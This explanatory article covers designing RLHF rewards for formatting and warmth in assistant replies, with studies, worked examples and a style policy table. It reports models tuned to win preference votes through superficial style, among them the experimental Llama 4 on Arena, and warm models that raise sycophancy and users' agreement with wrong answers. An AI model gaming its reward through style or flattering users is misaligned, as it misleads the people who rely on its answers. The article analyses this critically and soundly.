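# Structure and warmth in AI assistant replies, and how to design a reward that handles both

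## How human votes become a reward, and what structure and warmth mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write answers that people prefer. People read two answers to the same message and vote for the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those votes, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits qualities that no program can check, such as the clarity of an explanation or the kindness of a reply to a grieving person.

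Structure is the visible formatting that divides an answer, such as lists, headers and bold text. Warmth is, roughly, the impression of good intent that a reply leaves with its reader. Either can make an answer more useful, but a model can also produce structure or warmth that doesn't help, such as a list of steps that nobody needs or a sentence of sympathy that would suit any misfortune. The reward's designer has to reward usefulness rather than appearance, and most of the available evidence is human votes.

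### From votes to scores

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, applied these steps to a general assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate examples like these on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to raise its reward on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The team cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to "human values" more broadly.

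The reward is built from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one message and a label for the winner. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives a simple example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, the other mentions "the atmosphere and stuff", and the annotator picks the first. Developers collect these votes because judging answers is much easier than writing them. Far more people can pick the better of two condolence letters than could write it.

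The label records little of that judgement, however. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown; both answers may be good, or both wrong. Some teams let annotators grade the strength of a preference (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale) and then reduce the grade to a win or a loss before training. The label usually omits the reason for the vote as well. If the winning answer is more accurate, but also longer, friendlier and full of bullet points, the label doesn't separate the accuracy from the other qualities.

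A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which turns a message and a reply into a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores with votes. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the formula predicts that A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62% of the time.

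Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the two scores differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.47 when the voter chose the higher-scoring reply and 0.97 when they chose the other, so a vote that contradicts the current scores changes them more.

Predicted votes depend only on the differences between the scores of replies to the same message. If all those scores rise by the same amount, the predictions stay the same. A reward model therefore learns to rank replies to one message, but not how a good recipe compares with a good letter of condolence.

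The formula also assumes that one number can represent a preference. Lambert doubts this in *Lecture 8* because people's preferences shift with time and framing, they can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. People still use Bradley-Terry because it works well enough in practice.

### From scores to a trained assistant

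In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes replies and receives a reward for each. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

reward for a reply = r(reply) − β · log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

π(reply) is the probability that the policy gives to the reply, and π_ref(reply) is the probability under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's replies, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse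 into a single high-scoring kind of answer.

The choice of β strongly affects style. The same paper gives the exact policy that would maximise this objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two replies that the starting model finds equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.5. At β = 1 the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 62% of the time, just as often as people voted for it. At β = 0.1 the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a low β can still turn a mild majority among voters into something close to a fixed habit in the assistant.

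A reward model can also steer replies without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n replies to a message and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring replies, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt for this. Selection also amplifies small preferences. Suppose that one draft in ten is a list with headings and that the reward model always scores a list above prose. With 16 drafts, the chance that at least one is a list is 1 − 0.9^16, so the share of lists among the replies users get would rise from 10% to about 81%.

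Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal policy can be rearranged to give the reward for which any given policy would be ideal. That reward is β · log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply)) plus a term that depends only on the message. The extra term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Developers can therefore put the log ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

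DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs people voted on, without a separate reward model. Any preference for lists or soothing phrases in those pairs passes directly into the policy, and designers have no separate score to inspect and correct. They have to make corrections in the pairs or the training formula.

### What counts as structure

Structure here means layout only. A paragraph that gives the decision and then the reasons is well organised but has no structure in this sense. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reproduce two answers that isolate the difference quite well. The instruction was to name five countries that start with S. One model gave five names on a single line, separated by commas. Another wrote a cheerful sentence and then a numbered list of five names. Both answers were correct, and the GPT-4 judge preferred the list.

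Length is a separate feature from structure, although they tend to occur together because headers and introductory sentences add words. Zhang and colleagues count seven patterns: length, lists, bold text, emojis, links, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening ("Sure, here are..."). The last two are closer to tone than to structure, and rewarding them means rewarding a superficial kind of friendliness.

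### What counts as warmth

The definition of warmth comes from the stereotype content model in social psychology. According to this model, people who meet someone new separately judge that person's intentions towards them (warmth) and ability to carry those intentions out (competence). Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, list friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness under warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy under competence. People tend to judge warmth first and give it more weight. The two judgements are modestly correlated, because someone who likes a person will often think that person slightly more able.

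Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, apply the idea to AI. They define a language model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, with trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability as the signals. Under this definition, warmth depends on what the reader infers rather than on the wording itself, and whether the model feels anything is left open. To train warmer models, though, the researchers had to work with the wording, using expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validating phrases. Any reward for warmth has the same difficulty, because counting phrases is easier than measuring what readers infer from them.

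McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 participants and found that people judge AI systems by their warmth and competence. Participants who wrote freely about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's recommender mentioned both unprompted, and people rated a system as warmer when its interests aligned with human ones.

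A more recent experiment varied warmth and competence independently. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, gave 400 Americans ten tokens each and let them send any number to another player, human or AI. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could return some or none of them. A short description presented that player as wanting what was best for the participant or for itself, and as having a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. Participants sent an average of 6.3 tokens to the well-meaning AI players and 3.5 to the self-interested ones. Across humans and AI together, high skill raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6. The effect of warmth did not depend on the level of competence, which supports treating the two as separate judgements. A one-round game for pennies is very different from a conversation about a dying parent,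 but in this game a statement about whose interests the player served was enough to increase trust, without any sympathetic phrases.

Fiske and colleagues describe an asymmetry that is also relevant to stock sympathy. People know that kind behaviour is easy to control and that manners often demand it, so they take it as weak evidence of character, but they give a single unkind act a lot of weight. This evidence is about how people judge other people. If readers judge software the same way, a polite formula will improve their opinion of an assistant only slightly, while a reply that misses what the person needs may lower it considerably.

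### One message and three replies

A user might write, "My father moved into a hospice on Monday. I have to tell my nine-year-old tonight and I don't know how to start."

Reply A is a headed list of tips:

> **How to Talk to Your Child About Hospice**
>
> - **Choose the right moment:** Find a quiet time without distractions.
> - **Be honest:** Use clear, age-appropriate language.
> - **Avoid euphemisms:** Phrases like "going to sleep" can confuse children.
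> - **Invite questions:** Let your child know that any question is okay.
> - **Seek support:** Ask the hospice whether it offers family counselling.

Reply B offers sympathy:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Whatever you're feeling is valid, and there is no right or wrong way to handle something so difficult. I hope you can be gentle with yourself. You don't have to face this alone.

Reply C offers words to say:

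> I'm sorry about your dad. You could start with what has changed: "Grandpa moved on Monday to a place called a hospice. He's very ill, and the doctors can't make him better, but the nurses there are helping him stay comfortable." Then you could pause and wait for questions. If one of them is "Is he going to die?", you can say, "Yes. We don't know exactly when, but I'll tell you what I know." You don't have to cover everything tonight, and it's all right if you cry.

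Reply A gives sound advice and is the most comprehensive. It recommends age-appropriate language but doesn't supply any, so the parent still has to turn five tips into a first sentence before bedtime. Reply B acknowledges that the situation is hard, which some people may want before anything else. But it mentions neither the child nor tonight, and it would fit a divorce or a lost job equally well. Sympathy that stays the same whatever has happened is templated empathy. Reply C is a context-grounded reply, because its content depends on the facts in the message: the move on Monday, a child of nine, and a conversation a few hours away. However, it leaves out counselling and assumes that the family is willing to speak plainly about death.

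C is probably the best of the three for this parent, and its warmth comes mostly from the help it gives, with only a few words of condolence. A reward model has to rank C above both A and B on one scale. Yet the same parent might have asked on Sunday, "What should I pack for my father's move to the hospice?" A list would be the natural answer to that question, because the items would be harder to find in a tender paragraph.

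The Bradley-Terry formula allows a reward model to get both requests right, since the score depends on the message as well as the reply. But voters lean towards lists on the whole, as Zhang and colleagues found, and a reward model can fit many of their votes with a flat bonus for lists, without learning when a list helps. Paid raters also aren't the ones who have to speak to the child. Suppose 62 out of 100 of them choose A over C because it looks more thorough. The reward model learns to score A 0.5 higher than C. With β at 0.1, and a starting model equally likely to write either reply, the ideal policy would then write A about 148 times for every C, and the 38 people who voted for C would have almost no effect on what the parent reads.

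## Deciding when a reply should be a list and when it should be prose

The parent in the hospice example could reasonably want a packing list before the move and a few sentences to say aloud after it. For a reward to respect that difference, its designer has to write a policy for when each format fits before looking at any votes. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a voter who chose the list had a good reason or just liked the headings. For each kind of request, the policy should give the layout, the amount of warmth and the reason for both.

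### What lists do well and what they leave out

A numbered list suits a procedure because the reader keeps looking away from it. Someone resetting a router reads step 3, walks to the hallway, holds down a button, then comes back and uses the number to find their place. A table is usually better for comparisons. If three phone plans differ in price, data and contract length, a paragraph has to present nine facts, and the reader has to remember several of them to compare any two plans. Lists also help people who want one item out of many, such as a cook checking whether a recipe needs eggs.

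Lists work less well when the items depend on each other. Suppose a user has forgotten his sister's fortieth birthday and she hasn't answered his three texts. A typical list would include apologising sincerely, avoiding excuses, giving her space and planning a belated celebration. Each item is sensible, but the last two seem to conflict, and the list leaves out how they fit together. A prose answer might be: "Ring her tonight, because a fourth text is easy to ignore. If she doesn't pick up, leave it until the weekend, and save the dinner invitation until she's talking to you again." Much of the advice is in the reason, condition and timing given by "because", "if" and "until". The list also gives the celebration the same weight as the apology, and it sounds impersonal because it would suit anyone who had missed a birthday.

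Lists can avoid these faults, since a bullet point can include a reason, and prose can be generic too, as Reply B to the hospice message was. But a list makes it easy to leave the reason out, because a fragment like "give her space" looks complete on its own line. A reward that simply penalises bullet points may therefore achieve little, since the policy can remove the bullets and put the same fragments in a paragraph.

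### Whether lists make a reply feel colder

No user study appears to have changed only the formatting of a reply and measured how warm readers found it or whether they felt heard. One experiment varied the warmth while keeping the bullet points fixed, so it can't show what effect the bullet points have.

The closest test comes from medical communication. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) gave 1,309 people in the UK information about a fictional drug. Some read bullet points. Others read a narrative of about the same length, containing the same facts, in which the writer looks into the drug for a friend who has the disease. Readers found the narrative slightly more engaging (4.65 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and remembered slightly more of it (5.80 against 5.55 correct answers out of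 ten). When they could look back at the text, the two groups understood it about equally well. Readers trusted the bullet points slightly more (5.20 against 5.08), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence about warmth. Freeman and colleagues didn't ask about it, and their narrative removed the bullets but also added two characters and a story. Readers also spent longer on the narrative, an average of 3.6 minutes compared with 2.3 for the bullet points, which favours bullet points for someone in a hurry.

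The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only the format. The bullet points mentioned "a significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the narrative named blindness among the serious side effects. Narrative readers rated the drug as riskier and were less willing to license it (58 against 63 on a scale of 100). The researchers suspect the phrasing caused this, though they can't rule out that the narrative format made the risk more vivid. Anyone who turns lists into prose for a preference pair faces the same problem, because they have to add connecting words and each one can change the meaning.

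The other evidence against lists is even weaker. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), a study of how people and AI judge empathy, cites earlier research in which "rigid structures" and a lack of emotional validation made replies seem less empathetic, but those structures may have been fixed conversational scripts rather than lists. *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, uses a language model to play the user, and its instructions to that model include "I don't like bullet points" as a sample complaint. A simulated user that marks lists down may therefore only be following its examples, which reflect what the test's designers expected users to dislike. A team that used its scores as a reward would then be training on the designers' guess.

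The evidence that wording changes perceived warmth is much better. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) showed 275 Australians two short summaries of the same medical appointment, one by GPT-4 and one by a doctor, without saying which was which. About 62% found GPT-4's more empathetic. Readers mentioned its warmer tone, its use of people's names, and its description of a woman who "has" dementia where the doctor wrote "suffers from". Both summaries were plain paragraphs, so formatting can't explain the gap. Plain language may help too. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, Stephan, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gave each of 300 patients one of three versions of a dental X-ray report, and patients rated the tone of the simplified versions higher. However, both studies compared single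 texts that differed in several ways at once.

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) controlled the comparison more tightly. Its 234 participants each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before the answer, one group saw a statement of the chatbot's supportive intentions for five seconds, presented as its "thinking". A second group saw a statement about expertise, and a third saw nothing. The chatbot then wrote its suggestion from the same instructions in all three groups. Participants rated its warmth at 4.71 out of 7 after the supportive statement, 4.22 after the expert one and 4.01 with no statement. Perceived competence hardly changed. However, some participants felt let down because the supportive statement had led them to expect a more personal answer.

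The claim that lists make a reply feel less warm is therefore plausible but unproven, and a designer should have little confidence in it. A fairly simple test would show each reader one of two versions of the same reply, with identical sentences and only the line breaks and bullet marks changed. If the effect is as small as the one Freeman and colleagues found for engagement (0.12 standard deviations), a standard calculation gives about 1,100 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would need about 175 per version. Finding no difference among 50 colleagues would therefore be very weak evidence that lists have no effect.

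### Human-like wording and warmth

Designers often try to add warmth by making a model sound more like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested whether users want this. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

HumT(text) = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text) ]

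"Hello!" gets a positive score and a block of computer code a negative one. The researchers applied HumT to five large collections of preference pairs and found that the preferred replies were less human-like on average in all of them. The differences were small. The largest was about 4%, in PRISM, a collection with many conversations about contested values. (Because the score is a logarithm, averages of 0.04 and 0.08 correspond to ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08.)

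Greetings were a possible exception, since the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, replies about life advice sounded more human than replies about coding, but people still preferred the less human-like reply within each topic.

HumT had a correlation of 0.45 with a score for warmth, but 0.87 with a score for social closeness. The warmth score also came from GPT-2, which compared how well a text fits after "the friend said" and after "the stranger said". Four annotators' judgements broadly supported the scores, but the correlation is between two outputs of one model, not a direct measure of what readers feel. Taken at face value, it means that human-likeness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in warmth (0.45² ≈ 0.20), so a reply could be warm without pretending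 to be a person. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) also supports separating warmth from human-likeness, since instructions to write with empathy made a model's text seem more empathetic but less human.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to sound less human. Their method, DumT, applies direct preference optimisation to 500 pairs in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. They compared the trained model with the original, Llama 3 8B, on 500 prompts where the two differed noticeably in tone. People preferred DumT's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a gap that could be chance. The experiment shows that a developer can remove much of a model's human-like tone without making its replies less popular, but it doesn't show that users want that tone removed. Readers who chose DumT called it "less wordy" and "more to the point",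 and one disliked AI that pretends to care, while those who chose the original often called it friendly.

Cheng and colleagues evaluated DumT on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. DumT improved on reasoning and safety but got worse on the Chat portion, where a winning answer may open with a phrase like "Sure, I can help with that!" Chat makes up a quarter of the total score, so a team that picks a reward model by its RewardBench total is partly picking one that gives higher scores to this opening.

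These results can guide a style policy only to a limited extent, for two reasons. HumT scores only the first 300 characters of a reply, so it picks up pleasantries at the start but can miss a list further down. The preference data also cover general use, while Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people seeking emotional support preferred more empathetic language. The average vote is therefore a poor guide for replying to someone who is bereaved, though it is a reasonable one for coding questions.

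### Warmth in factual answers

If someone only wants a fact, warmth adds little and may do some harm. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one, which rewrote the neutral answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could check anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

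Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. That depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. But warmth made people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. The estimated effect was 0.72 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.03), which roughly doubles the odds of agreement.

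Warmth may make people agree more with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. This account is simpler than Yazan and colleagues' conclusion, that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when their sources conflict, and it fits their figures at least as well. The estimate was almost the same when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057) as when it was wrong. The warm chatbot's users also weren't significantly less accurate on the questions it got wrong. The risk still matters, because users can't tell in advance which answers are wrong.

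A designer can avoid most of this risk with little effort. In *Mind the Style* (2026), participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, which is above the midpoint, and the warm chatbot's at 5.66. Plain factual answers don't seem to strike people as cold. The paper also cites earlier work in which a warm style could seem unsuitable for strongly goal-directed tasks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

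Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that its apps give Claude before a conversation begins. The Claude 4 prompt of May 2025 told Claude to use sentences or paragraphs, not lists, in casual, emotional and advice-driven conversations. A later prompt added that Claude should avoid bullet points when declining a request, because the extra care of prose can make the refusal easier to take. Both instructions apply the claim that lists are cold. That claim may well be right, but Anthropic was relying on judgement rather than on any published test of formatting.

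A blanket rule against lists in emotional conversations would also fail a frightened person who needs instructions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for frank advice that fits the person's situation and comes from real care rather than defensive caution, and it generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. This is a better guide because it allows either a list or a paragraph, depending on what the person needs. However, two raters can interpret the same sentence about care differently, so that one rewards a list and the other rewards prose.

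OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 editions had a chapter on style, with entries on topics such as directness, professional tone and Markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullets. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganised version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with guidance that follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

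Broad values may be enough to guide a capable model when it writes a reply. They are less useful for training a reward, because raters and reward models need to agree on what counts as a good answer to a particular message, so someone still has to decide what "care" implies about using bullet points. A system prompt can't replace those decisions. If the reward favoured lists during training, the prompt has to counteract that habit in every conversation.

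### Writing the policy as a table

The most useful way to sort requests is by what the person will do with the reply. Sorting by topic fails because packing for a hospice stay and explaining hospice to a child share a topic but need different layouts.

For emotional messages, the main division is between people who want advice and people who want to be heard. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that language models already soothe and endorse more when replying to venting than to requests for advice. The endorsement may be a bad habit, and untrained readers found it particularly hard to notice. A policy should therefore treat comfort and agreement separately. If a user complains that her manager took credit for her work, the reply can acknowledge how galling that is without calling the manager dishonest based only on her account.

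Everyday problems, such as habits, are harder to classify. One participant in the experiment by Cox and colleagues said that a habit wasn't emotional enough to need deep support, but the supportive statement raised perceived warmth by 0.70 points for both habits and upsetting situations. A little warmth probably does no harm with a habit, but the suggestion should take up most of the reply.

The mixed case needs the most care. A user might write, "I'm in Lisbon and someone has taken my bag with my passport and both cards. I fly home tomorrow and I can't think straight." A good reply could be:

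> What a horrible thing to happen the day before a flight. You can start sorting it out from where you are. In this order, I would:
>
> 1. freeze both cards in your banking app, or ring the bank if you can't log in, because a thief can use them within minutes.
> 2. ring your embassy or consulate, tell them when your flight leaves, and ask about an emergency travel document.
> 3. report the theft to the police and ask for a written copy of the report, which your insurer will probably want.
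> 4. ask the airline to move your flight if the consulate can't help in time.
>
> If you tell me your nationality, I can help you find the right consulate.

Numbering the steps lets a shaken person follow their order without having to work it out from a paragraph. Each step keeps its reason or the condition that makes it necessary, and the sympathy takes one sentence and refers to the flight. The steps may also come across as caring. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that stating concrete actions helps a reply seem empathetic, and that longer replies got higher compassion ratings. Longer replies also tend to contain more useful content, so the second finding is no reason to pad the reply. A reward that favored prose whenever a message sounded upset would give this reply a lower score.

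Some messages won't fit a single row of the table. "My landlord wants us out by Friday" could be a request for legal steps or the start of a longer complaint, and a short reply with the most urgent fact and one question is safer than guessing. The default should give way if the user explicitly asks for a list or has chosen a tone in the settings. Before using the table to assign tones in training, a team can ask two people to sort a hundred real messages independently. The team should reword the rows if the two often disagree about which one applies.

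| What the person needs | Example | Style | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | "When did Portugal join the EU?" | One or two plain sentences, without praise or emojis | Warmth adds little here, and Yazan and colleagues found more agreement with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm |
| Steps to carry out | "How do I reset my router?" | Numbered list, one action per step | The reader looks away and has to find their place again |
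| A choice between options | "Which of these three phone plans should I get?" | Small table, then a recommendation in prose | The table holds the facts, and the prose can say which of them matter to this person |
| Help with an everyday habit | "I keep skipping the gym after work." | Short prose with one or two suggestions and a light, friendly tone | The advice depends on the person's routine, and heavy sympathy can seem out of place |
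| To be heard | "My manager took credit for my work again." | Prose that responds to what happened, with no plan unless the person asks for one | A list would answer a question nobody asked, and comfort shouldn't turn into automatic agreement |
| Exact steps while distressed | "Someone has taken my passport and I fly tomorrow." | One specific sentence of sympathy, then numbered steps with reasons | The order is urgent and hard to work out under stress, and practical help can itself show care |

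## Measuring how far votes and reward models favour formatting

Once a style policy exists, its designer can check whether the votes and the reward match it. The check should follow the order of training, from people's votes to the dataset, the reward model and the assistant's replies. Counting lists only in the finished replies might show that there are too many, but not whether to fix the preference pairs, the reward or the training run.

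### Adding style to the vote regression

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) type a question, see two anonymous answers and vote on which is better. The site ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores each model rather than each reply. A model can therefore climb the ranking by being right more often or by formatting its answers in a way that voters like.

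LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by the group that ran the site at the time, introduced a way to separate the two, known as style control. It adds four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_length·z_length + γ_lists·z_lists + γ_headers·z_headers + γ_bold·z_bold)

β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models. Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, lists, headers or bold text. Each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes, and the regression estimates it together with the models' scores. To get z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales the features to make their weights comparable.

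| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between equally strong models. One extra unit of lists would add less than a percentage point. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, because answers with more lists tend to be longer. Since these features usually appear together, the estimates of their separate effects could change with a different sample of votes.

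The correction moved some models a long way. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. First place didn't change. Five models had shared sixth place before the correction, so a modest drop in score could move a model down several ranks. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th in LMSYS's overall table and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially.

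Formatting can affect a model's ranking noticeably even though its weights are small. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, and controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

Style control deals fairly well with the objection that better models write longer answers, since every model has its own score, but it doesn't account for a particular answer being longer because it explains more. LMSYS gives the example of worked reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, and says it hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

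A second platform shows how misleading these weights can be. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare two answers mid-conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thinking, but acknowledges that some unmeasured feature could explain the result. This is weak evidence for adding a delay, and the same caution applies to the weights for length and formatting, which come from the same kind of regression.

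Later analyses agree more about bold text than about lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. LMArena released 140,000 conversations alongside *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* in 2025, and Liu (2026) used them to predict winners from eleven style features alone. Given one winning and one losing answer, his model ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time. Word count mattered most, followed by bold text, while extra bullet points slightly reduced the chance of winning. This is a personal project with hand-picked features, but its result for lists fits the small weight that LMSYS found for them after accounting for length.

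The weights also vary with the kind of request. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the team noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on search questions, and stopped applying style control there by default. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for describing what voters reward, found structured formatting relevant in 71% of general Arena data but only 20% of PRISM, where many conversations concern contested values. A weight from general Arena votes is therefore weak evidence about a conversation like the parent's in the hospice example. A team with enough votes of its own should fit the regression separately for each row of its style table.

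### Emotional tone and the Llama 4 dispute

In a later post, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the regression and called this sentiment control. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. When Arena controlled for style, tone and emojis together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

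These win rates are weak evidence that warmth wins votes. They don't adjust for which models wrote the cheerful answers. The classifier also had instructions to ignore the user's messages, so its labels don't reflect whether cheerfulness suited the request. It would have labelled an exuberant reply to the hospice message as very positive. The request clearly matters, because very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with prompts like "Roast me".

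The experimental Llama 4 became the best-known case of a model tuned for these votes. In April 2025 it ranked second on the site, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users of Meta's public version noticed that its answers lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The site's operators published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also changed their rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's published answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

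Meta had disclosed part of this. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules didn't forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name, though readers had no notice that the results didn't apply to the public model. Neowin later reported that the unmodified Maverick ranked below months-old rivals.

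Meta may have changed more than the style, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of emojis. Repeated testing could also have raised the score before the drop. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. If 27 equally good variants differed in score only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

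Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of the site's data in the training mix from none to 70% lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a model can learn what wins on a particular site. The experiment didn't isolate formatting, but style is probably one of the easier things to learn.

### Counting lists in preference datasets

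A simpler check, which works on any preference dataset, is to count how often lists appear in the preferred answers and in the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues did this in the final version of their paper on format bias, published in 2025.

| Dataset | Who chose | Lists, preferred / rejected | Bold, preferred / rejected | Average words, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 192 / 160 |
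| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring four qualities | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 198 / 175 |

The gap for lists is 7 percentage points when people judge and nearly 12 when GPT-4 judges in AlpacaEval, a test that compares models' answers to 805 prompts. The 2024 preprint reported a 14-point gap for AlpacaEval (57.2% and 43.0%), from a somewhat different set of comparisons. In both versions GPT-4 appears to favour lists more than people do, although people and GPT-4 judged different prompts and answers.

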